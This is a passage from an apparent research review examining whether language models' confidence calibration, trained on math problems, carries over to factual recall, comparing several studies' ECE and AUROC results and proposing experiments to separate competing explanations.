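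AUROC, which doesn't have this problem, rose by 0.08 on facts in both math-trained models, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 on math. Chinese SimpleQA gives the most reliable estimate because it has 3,000 questions and the models got several hundred right. On that benchmark, AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.730 for the 4B model and from 0.579 to 0.676 for the 8B model. On SimpleQA, the trained models got only 20 and 28 questions right, too few to measure AUROC well.

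Zhang and colleagues don't report how the fact-trained model did on facts. That result would show how well a model of this size can be calibrated on facts when it trains on them. Without it, an ECE of 0.597 could mean that little calibration carried over from math, or that small models are poorly calibrated on facts however they are trained.

Grading may have made all the models in this study look more overconfident on facts than they were. Qwen3-8B got 24% right on TriviaQA, compared with 55% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues' model reasoned before answering, but reasoning changed TriviaQA accuracy by only a few points in the larger Qwen3-32B. Stricter answer matching could explain more of the difference if it marked some right answers wrong.

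### Similar gains and opposite verdicts

Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each trained a 4B model on math, and the two models improved by similar amounts on SimpleQA. Even so, Wu and colleagues say calibration transfers, while Zhang and colleagues say it transfers poorly.

| Study | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
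| Wu and colleagues | 0.821 | 0.459 | 0.561 | 0.704 | 5.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.912 | 0.623 | 0.481 | 0.662 | 2.0% |

Training reduced calibration error by 44% in Wu and colleagues' model and by 32% in Zhang and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues report smECE and Zhang and colleagues report ECE, but when a model is overconfident at every confidence level, both metrics mostly measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

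The two teams reach different verdicts because they use different standards. Wu and colleagues compare their model with the version before training and with much larger models, and it looks good against both. Zhang and colleagues compare theirs with the low error that the same training reaches on math, and with their own method's results on facts. Each standard also favors the method its paper proposes. For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, both trained models are still badly calibrated, since they state 50% to 65% confidence on average and are almost always wrong.

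### Lower confidence that hardly varies

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) got a much lower ECE on factual questions, but the model's confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Following Damani and colleagues' setup, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 math problems from the Big-Math collection. They tested factual recall on SimpleQA, TriviaQA and an open version of Natural Questions.

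The paper compares RLCR with its own method, RL-ARC, which also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. If $c$ is the model's confidence in its answer and $r$ is its confidence in its reasoning, RL-ARC subtracts $0.4(c - r)^2$ from the RLCR reward when the answer is right and $0.15r^2$ when it is wrong. The idea is that a model should be confident in an answer only if it is also confident in the reasoning behind it.

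| Training on math | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Factual accuracy | Factual ECE | Factual AUROC | Factual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 39.1% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 40.3% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 40.2% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 41.2% | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

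ECE alone overstates the transfer. RLCR's ECE was as good on facts as on math, but an AUROC of 0.54 means that the model's confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Giving every answer in a factual set the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy on that set, would have produced a Brier score of at most 0.24, better than that of either trained model.

The RLCR model seems to state about 65% confidence almost regardless of the question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it got 90% right and had an ECE of 0.24. On Big-Math, it got 66% right and had an ECE of 0.03. Always stating 65% would give an ECE of about 0.25 on GSM8K, 0.01 on Big-Math and 0.25 on the factual sets, very close to the actual results. ECE carried over so well partly because the model's factual accuracy, averaged over the three sets, wasn't very far from 65%. On SimpleQA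 alone, always stating 65% would leave a model badly overconfident.

As a control, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the RL-ARC model's confidence scores among its answers. On six test sets outside math, half of them factual, ECE was 0.50 with correctness-only training, 0.16 with RL-ARC, and 0.19 with RL-ARC after shuffling. About nine tenths of the improvement in ECE therefore remained when the scores had no connection to particular answers, although, as Lee and Lee point out, the spread of scores alone can't explain the whole improvement.

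RL-ARC's advantage over RLCR on facts is also less clear than it looks. Its extra penalties reward a model for stating a confidence slightly below its true probability of being right. With the default weights, a model that is 60% likely to be right gets the most reward by stating about 57%. This lower confidence, together with one point of extra accuracy, could explain most of the 0.04 difference in ECE. AUROC was the same for both methods.

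Two other models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, learned to discriminate much better on math, so they had more improvement that could carry over. Lee and Lee's combined results for these models cover the same six sets outside math, so they don't isolate factual recall. Each cell lists the result before, then after, RLCR training on math.

| Model | Math ECE | Math AUROC | ECE outside math | AUROC outside math |
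|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42, 0.16 | 0.51, 0.76 | 0.34, 0.22 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.63, 0.29 | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.44, 0.28 | 0.61, 0.64 |

ECE improved both on math and elsewhere, but AUROC improved mostly on math, rising by 0.25 and 0.19 there and by only 0.01 and 0.03 elsewhere. RL-ARC did somewhat better with Qwen3-8B, reaching an AUROC of 0.69 outside math.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B is especially relevant because it was already a reasoning model before this training. Wu and colleagues started from an instruct model, and Zhang and colleagues switched thinking off, so neither tested the long traces in which a reasoning model might compare several answers to a factual question. Lee and Lee capped responses at 4,096 tokens, which may also have limited this kind of comparison. None of these experiments tested how well confidence training transfers in a large reasoning model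 that thinks at length.

Lee and Lee also reran a version of Wu and colleagues' method on Qwen3-8B. On math, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.17 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.71. Outside math, ECE fell only from 0.34 to 0.31, and AUROC dropped from 0.65 to 0.60. This counts against a general meta-skill, but not decisively, because the rerun combined confidence scores from different steps of the reasoning, while the model Wu and colleagues tested on SimpleQA gave one score for the whole answer.

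A separate confidence estimator also transferred poorly from math. Lee and Lee trained one on math to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right, after the model itself had been trained on correctness alone. The estimator's AUROC was 0.83 on math but 0.57 outside it. The signs of a wrong math answer seem to be of limited use for spotting other errors, even for a dedicated estimator.

### Recalibrating on the factual questions themselves

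Zhang and colleagues' own method, test-time calibration learning (TTCL), gives some idea of how much room for improvement math training leaves. TTCL trains the model on the test questions without the correct answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and each answer's share of the responses becomes its target confidence. If 24 of the 32 responses give one date and 8 give another, the targets are 75% and 25%. The method also rewards the most common answer as though it were correct.

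Training on the shares reduced calibration error much more than training on the majority vote. When Zhang and colleagues trained an untouched Qwen3-8B to predict only whether its answer matched the majority, its ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.873 to 0.751. With the shares as targets, it fell to 0.190.

Agreement can also reinforce itself. Zhang and colleagues describe four AIME problems where a model increasingly gave the same wrong answer while its confidence rose toward 100%. To slow this down, TTCL keeps the targets fixed during each pass through the data, then moves them only 1% of the way toward the latest shares.

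TTCL lowered the math-trained 8B model's average ECE on the five factual sets from 0.674 to 0.301 and raised its average AUROC from 0.662 to 0.788. For the 4B model, ECE fell from 0.597 to 0.279 and AUROC rose from 0.718 to 0.815. When asked again about *Jessica Jones*, the recalibrated 8B model gave a different wrong date, but with 10% confidence. Agreement among the models' answers evidently contained much more information about their factual memory than they had learned to express through math training.

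TTCL trains and tests on the same questions, so these results don't show what a general skill of judging one's memory could achieve. Three of the factual sets had only 200 questions, and the model went through them ten times, so it could have learned a suitable confidence for each question. Zhang and colleagues checked that the recalibrated models kept their accuracy on other kinds of tests, but didn't check whether their calibration improved there.

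TTCL also can't correct a factual error that a model repeats consistently. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method's training objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between the agreement among responses and the true chance of being right. If a model gives the same wrong date in 30 of 32 responses, the confidence target is 94% but the true chance that the date is right is zero, so the guarantee helps little.

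Zhang and colleagues applied TTCL to both the original models and the math-trained ones. Comparing the results gives another test of what math training contributes. The table shows averages over the four factual sets where they tested both.

| Model | Starting point for TTCL | ECE after TTCL | AUROC after TTCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original model | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | Math-trained model | 0.27 | 0.82 |
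| Qwen3-8B | Original model | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Math-trained model | 0.32 | 0.79 |

Both math-trained models ended up with slightly worse ECE, but their AUROC was higher by 0.03 and 0.05. Zhang and colleagues print two different sets of results for the original 4B model on HotpotQA, but the order is the same with either. The differences are small and there is no sign that the researchers repeated the training runs, so this is weak evidence that practice at judging math answers helps a model learn to rank its factual answers.

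## Explanations of the gap, tested against the evidence

On obscure facts, reasoning models are far too confident on average, and their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much less well than it does on math. An explanation can account for one of these failures but not the other.

### Checking a derivation and checking a memory

A model can check a base in the AIME problem by dividing, but it can't check the date of a gold certification without looking it up. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and it has a check that 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers pass. Then

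$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.20} = 0.88,$$

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.05}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.80} = 0.09.$$

A model that recalls a date may have no way to check it except to reconsider whether it seems right. Most wrong dates will pass this check, because whatever led the model to produce them also makes them seem right. If 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones pass, a model that starts with 60% confidence should move only to 63% after a pass and 33% after a failure.

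A model that reports these probabilities has an AUROC of $(1 + s - f)/2$, where $s$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that pass the check. That gives 0.875 for the math check and 0.55 for the memory check. These values come from invented pass rates, but they are not far from the AUROCs that Zeng and colleagues measured for reasoning models, which were about 0.81 to 0.94 on AIME and 0.61 to 0.71 on SimpleQA.

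But both of these imaginary models are perfectly calibrated. The difficulty of checking a memory can therefore explain poor discrimination on facts, but it doesn't explain a stated confidence of 80% when 3% of answers are right.

The checking explanation also predicts that working through a problem should improve a model's confidence estimates more on math than on facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits, because answering raised its AUROC much more on math than on TriviaQA. Kale's five small instruct models don't fit, because they gained slightly more on facts. GPT-5 doesn't fit either, because its AUROC was higher on SimpleQA than on BeyondAIME.

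### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured directly whether models can pick out their own right answers. A model answers a question 128 times, scores each answer itself, and keeps only the answers with high scores. The generation–verification gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the kept answers} - \text{accuracy of all the answers}.$$

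Song and colleagues found that every Qwen2 model they tested gained less than 1 percentage point on Natural Questions from filtering its answers by its own scores. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, got 41% of its answers right and gained at most 0.3 points. On the math sets GSM8K and MATH, medium-sized and large models always gained when they reasoned before scoring an answer. Song and colleagues had expected this difference. They argue that answering a trivia question depends on having learned the fact, and that checking the answer adds little.

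The scoring method weakens the comparison somewhat. For Natural Questions, the models scored an answer by the probability they gave to the word "Correct", without reasoning first. This method was less reliable on math too, though it still raised the accuracy of Qwen2 models by 2 to 5 points in a separate comparison of scoring methods, apparently on math problems. All the models tested were base models from 2024 or earlier, with no reasoning training.

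Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle but can still be hard for a model to check. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained essentially nothing from checking their own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9% of the puzzles, but using its own checks to filter its solutions raised its accuracy by 17 points. Better checking on math may therefore require practice at checking, which reasoning training provides.

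The filtering in this experiment compares answers to the same question, so a gap of zero on facts means that a model's confidence doesn't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones it gives. Its confidence could still be higher on the birthdays of presidents, which it usually gets right, than on those of minor poets, which it usually gets wrong, and this would raise an AUROC that pools answers to many questions. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* showed this pattern. GPT-5's high AUROC on SimpleQA is compatible with the checking explanation if it comes from such differences between topics. An AUROC calculated separately for each question would show whether it does, but Wu and colleagues report only the pooled figure.

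Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models often verify facts better than they generate them. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested the models after each pass through the data. The models learned to recognize a fact as true before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the earlier ones collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. A model that has seen an obscure fact only a few times could similarly be able to recognize it but not recall it.

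Released models show a similar gap. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort was right half the time. When the question supplied a score, the model accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. A check with those rates would raise a 60% prior to 91% when it accepted an answer and lower it to 25% when it rejected one, so this memory check is about as good as the invented math check.

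The two studies disagree mostly because their wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own errors. A model's own wrong answer is one it already found likely, so it should be harder to reject. Another test by Davidson and colleagues supports this. They asked models whether a song had held a certain place on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. Models rejected a wrong song less often when it had held that place in the week before or after than when it was picked at random from the top ten. None of these studies measured how often a current frontier model accepts its own wrong answers to factual questions, and the checking explanation depends on that rate.

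Recognition can also fail to separate rival answers when a model considers them one at a time. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as true. Putting the candidates side by side might help, but the researchers didn't test that.

More reasoning didn't improve verification overall. At higher effort, GPT-5.4 became more likely to accept both right and wrong statements, while Gemini 3's bias toward accepting statements shrank. This resembles the earlier finding that extra effort makes some models more willing to answer and others less so.

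### Thinking can recover a memory

The strongest objection to the checking explanation is that a model can use its reasoning trace for more than checking an answer. It can consider rival answers, and Yoon and colleagues found that a model became more overconfident when they removed these from its trace. It can also write down related facts that make the right answer easier to recall.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Thinking raised this share for every model on both SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. In some settings, it nearly doubled the share for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. Questions that needed several steps didn't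 benefit more than simple ones, so the gains came mainly from better recall.

To find out why thinking improves factual recall, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA Verified, the model answered 20.6% of questions correctly without thinking, 26.2% with the meaningless trace and about 27.9% with its real one. On EntityQuestions, the corresponding figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. A single "Let me think." helped less than repeating it. The model evidently used the extra tokens for computation that the text doesn't show, although on SimpleQA Verified the benefit faded when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

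Related facts also helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. The model answered correctly more often with these facts than with filler of similar length. In one example, it named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but named the right one after listing the earlier kings. The list probably helps with confidence too, since a name that fits after the ninth king has some support beyond familiarity.

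However, the model also recalls the supporting facts from memory, and some are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a second model that could search the web. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when every fact in the reasoning trace was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

The odds that an answer was right were about 2 times as high with a clean trace as without one on SimpleQA Verified, and about 5 times as high on EntityQuestions. In the Bayes example, passing rather than failing multiplies the odds by 76 for the math check and by 3.4 for the memory check. So even a model that could identify exactly which of its supporting facts were true would have only modest evidence about whether its answer was right. Part of the difference between clean and other traces also arises because some questions are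 harder than others. When Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question, the difference shrank but remained.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that most factual errors in frontier models are failures of recall. They built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it, or answer a question about it, given the preceding text in the article. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They counted a fact as known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, two of them in reverse (who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, instead of where Oasis played theirs). Without thinking, the same models failed this test on 25% to 33% of the facts. With thinking, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without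 it.

Models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. So a model may have useful information about an answer it can't yet produce. This weakens the claim that thinking can't help models recall facts, at least for facts found in Wikipedia. The finding doesn't apply to facts a model never stored, and SimpleQA may contain more of those.

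Both studies measured accuracy, so neither establishes that thinking improves confidence. The filler-text result leaves open the possibility that most of the gain in recall comes from computation that leaves no trace in the text. If so, a model that bases its confidence on how its reasoning reads would miss that gain. Calderon et al. and Gekhman et al. could test this with their existing designs by asking the model to state its confidence in each answer.

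### A confidence scale learned at one level of accuracy

The model may be so confident about facts because it learned how much confidence each cue justifies on math problems it often gets right, then applied the same levels to factual questions it almost always gets wrong. This explanation is simpler than poor checking, which doesn't account for the high confidence.

Suppose a cue, such as an answer coming to mind at once, triples the odds of being right. If $b$ is the share of all answers that are right, the correct confidence $p$ when the cue is present satisfies

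$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 3 \times \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

At $b = 50\%$ the odds rise from 1 to 3, and the correct confidence is 75%. At $b = 6\%$ the odds rise from 0.064 to 0.19, and the correct confidence is only 16%.

Suppose the cue appears with 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones in both math and factual recall. The model learns on math to give 75% confidence when the cue is present and 25% when it is absent, and it does the same on factual questions.

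| | Math, 50% right | Facts, 6% right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the cue | 50% | 28% |
| Right among answers with the cue | 75% | 16% |
| Right among answers without it | 25% | 2% |
| Average stated confidence | 50% | 39% |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The model's confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but it is no longer calibrated. Average confidence falls slightly because the cue is rarer among wrong answers, but it falls far too little to match the drop in accuracy.

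A carried-over confidence scale could explain why the small model that Wu and colleagues trained on math seems to have been nearly as confident on SimpleQA as on BeyondAIME. But it can't explain why the model's AUROC was also lower on SimpleQA. The cues behind its confidence must have become less informative. Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B, whose confidence hardly varied, is closer to an extreme case with hardly any cues.

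Two results from Zhang and colleagues don't fit the simple version of this explanation. Their math-trained 8B model was less confident on hard math problems, so it had learned cues for difficulty and not just one general level of confidence. These cues failed on SimpleQA, perhaps because a question about an obscure date looks as short and simple as one about a famous date.

The other result is that Zhang and colleagues' 4B model, trained on facts, was overconfident on math, with 58% stated confidence and 40% accuracy. If it had learned its confidence scale from factual questions, which it usually gets wrong, it should have been underconfident. The training questions were easier than SimpleQA, and the paper doesn't report the model's accuracy on them. But the untrained model averaged only 9% accuracy across the five factual test sets, so a scale learned from facts should probably have given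 confidence well below 58%.

Accuracy during training may therefore matter less than whether the model has any cue that the questions have become harder. GPT-5 was only slightly overconfident on SimpleQA, perhaps because it has such a cue or because its developers trained it to be cautious on questions of that kind.

### Different signals inside the model

A model might use different internal signals to estimate whether its derivations are correct and whether its recalled facts are correct. Training it to report one signal would then do little to improve how it reports the other, even if both signals are good.

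Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for such signals in small open models. They took 50 multiple-choice questions and recorded a model's internal activations as it read each question with a right or a wrong answer attached. The average difference between the two,

$$d = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \bigl( h_i^{\text{right}} - \bar{h}_i^{\text{wrong}} \bigr),$$

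gives a direction in the space of activations. An answer scores higher the further its activations lie along this direction. Used to judge single answers, the score had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability that the model assigned to the answer's words. The models therefore represented something about correctness that their output probabilities didn't fully reflect.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for different tests had little in common. They compared directions for ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU high-school biology, and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In two of three small models, the absolute cosine between any two directions was below 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction from ARC-Challenge helped on some MMLU subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

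This is weaker evidence for separate signals than it may seem. The ARC-Challenge direction improved accuracy on related MMLU subjects by 6 to 20 percentage points over the usual scoring method, so a small cosine doesn't rule out useful transfer. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Estimating a direction from 50 examples adds noise, which pushes the cosine toward zero. Also, none of the three tests is a math test.

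Armstrong and colleagues also discuss mixed evidence from earlier work. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models' assessments of their own answers were partly calibrated. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that one direction for truth worked across different kinds of facts. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that probes for correctness worked across similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual retrieval, but failed on very different ones.

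The closest tests of math against facts used Kale's predictors, which gave no consistent benefit across domains, and Lee and Lee's estimator, which did much worse outside math. Both results favor the explanation that models have at least partly separate signals for math and factual recall. But a predictor can also fail to transfer because it learned a shortcut that works only in its own domain, even if the model has a signal that would work in both.

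One reason to suspect this is that, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on facts improved AUROC on math about two thirds as much as training on math did, which shouldn't happen if the signals are entirely separate. The asymmetry might arise because math answers come with visible working, so training on math can reward a model for noticing an untidy derivation, which doesn't help with a question answered in one line. Training on facts offers fewer such cues, so the model may have to rely on something more general that also helps on math, such as how strongly it prefers one answer to others. This explanation is speculative and rests on a single fact-trained model.

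A model can also have a signal and fail to use it. Jung and Gonen tested six instruct models on their full set of invented names. The models treated a name as real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Whether confidence transfers may therefore depend on what prompts the model to use its stored knowledge, as well as on what that knowledge is.

### Agreement among a model's answers

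The explanations so far concern what a model says about an answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a theory about the answers themselves. They sample many responses to a question and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If $B(z)$ is the answer that a response $z$ expresses, the model's semantic confidence is the share of its most common answer,

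$$c(x) = \max_k \, P\bigl(B(z) = k \mid x\bigr).$$

The model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where this share is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

In the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, pretraining favors calibrated answers for the same reason it favors calibrated probabilities for text. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on each question in a group, but that answer is right on only 60% of the questions. Making the most common answer less probable would then reduce the model's prediction error. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its error. They assume that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn.

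To make the adjustment, a model must be able to predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible for the capital of France but much less so for a hard math problem, where the model reaches its answer by working through the steps. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer at once, and gives no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning or with chain of thought on hard problems. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only the link between calibration and prediction error, and rely on partial results and experiments for the rest.

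The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, response style and question set. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated on math, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many instruct models were overconfident. With chain of thought, both base and instruct models became poorly calibrated on math. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. On grade-school math, the models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

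In these results, reasoning harms calibration on math, which seems to reverse the pattern in the rest of the evidence. But a model's stated confidence can be well calibrated even when the agreement among its attempts is not. For example, a model might reach the right answer in 60% of its attempts at every problem, while its errors scatter over many different answers. Its most common answer would almost always be right but have a share of only 60%, so measured by agreement, the model would be underconfident by about 0.40. Nakkiran and colleagues found this kind of underconfidence in base models that used chain of thought. If the model can also apply the math check from the Bayes example to each attempt, its stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.875.

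The result on SimpleQA matters more for factual recall. When a base model can't recall an obscure date, its repeated answers apparently vary about as much as they should. So the information needed to report low confidence is present after pretraining, even on questions written to be hard. Zhang and colleagues' recalibration method is consistent with this. It made stated confidence on facts much more accurate by teaching models to predict how often their own answers agree, which is also evidence against the idea that models can't represent how unreliable their memories are. Models may lose some of that information in later training, or keep it without expressing it.

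The theory applies only to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where popular errors could make a wrong answer the most common one. The restriction to similar questions could also explain why confidence training on math might not carry over to questions unlike the training problems.

Reinforcement learning on facts could show how agreement among a model's answers diverges from their accuracy. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small instruct models for answering factual questions correctly, with no reasoning allowed. Accuracy on held-out questions from Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 points, apparently because training made the models more likely to give right answers that they had previously given only rarely. When the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples before training,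 the trained model gave it as its main answer about half the time.

On SimpleQA, accuracy changed by less than a point in every model. If training also made the models' answers there more uniform, the models would have become more overconfident, as measured by agreement among their answers. Yang and colleagues report accuracy gains but not the calibration results that would test this. For the original models, taking the most common of 32 answers helped only slightly, so the right answer was often among the 32 but not the most common. Agreement can therefore indicate that a model is unsure without identifying which answer to choose.

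### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The incentive to guess explains why a model attempts questions it used to decline, but not why it states high confidence in its guesses. Higher accuracy accounts for most of the improvement in ECE on AIME, but not for the large gains in AUROC there. The small gains in AUROC on SimpleQA are consistent with models having difficulty checking their memories, and much of the remaining overconfidence is consistent with models carrying over their confidence scale from math. These explanations can all be true at once, and most published comparisons change several of the relevant conditions together.

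Researchers could control for accuracy by choosing math problems and factual questions that the same model gets right half the time, then comparing its confidence on the two sets. If the confidence scale is the main problem, ECE should be similar on both. If recalled facts are harder for the model to check than math answers, AUROC should remain lower on facts. Researchers should also test how well the model's confidence ranks several answers to the same question, because a model can reach a good pooled AUROC just by recognizing familiar topics.

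A second experiment could train one copy of a model to state its confidence on math problems it solves half the time, and another copy on problems it solves 6% of the time. If the model carries its confidence scale over from math to facts, the second copy should have a much lower ECE on SimpleQA than the first and be underconfident on TriviaQA. If the second copy instead does well on both, it has learned to recognize difficulty. If neither copy changes much on facts, separate internal signals for math and facts become a more likely explanation.

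The effect of visible working could also be tested by training two copies of a model to state their confidence on math problems matched for accuracy, one after a full derivation and the other after only a final answer. If visible working encourages the model to rely on cues that are absent in factual recall, the copy trained without it should gain more AUROC on factual questions. If confidence in math and in factual recall depends on entirely separate signals, neither copy should gain on them.

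Probes could help distinguish a missing signal from an unreported one. Researchers could train one probe on math and another on facts, at the same layer of the same model, and test each on both domains before and after confidence training. If the factual probe separates right answers from wrong ones but stated confidence doesn't, the model has information it isn't reporting. If neither the probe nor agreement among repeated answers separates them, there may be little for the model to report. Kale's experiments come closest to this design, but they used instruct models without training them to report their confidence.
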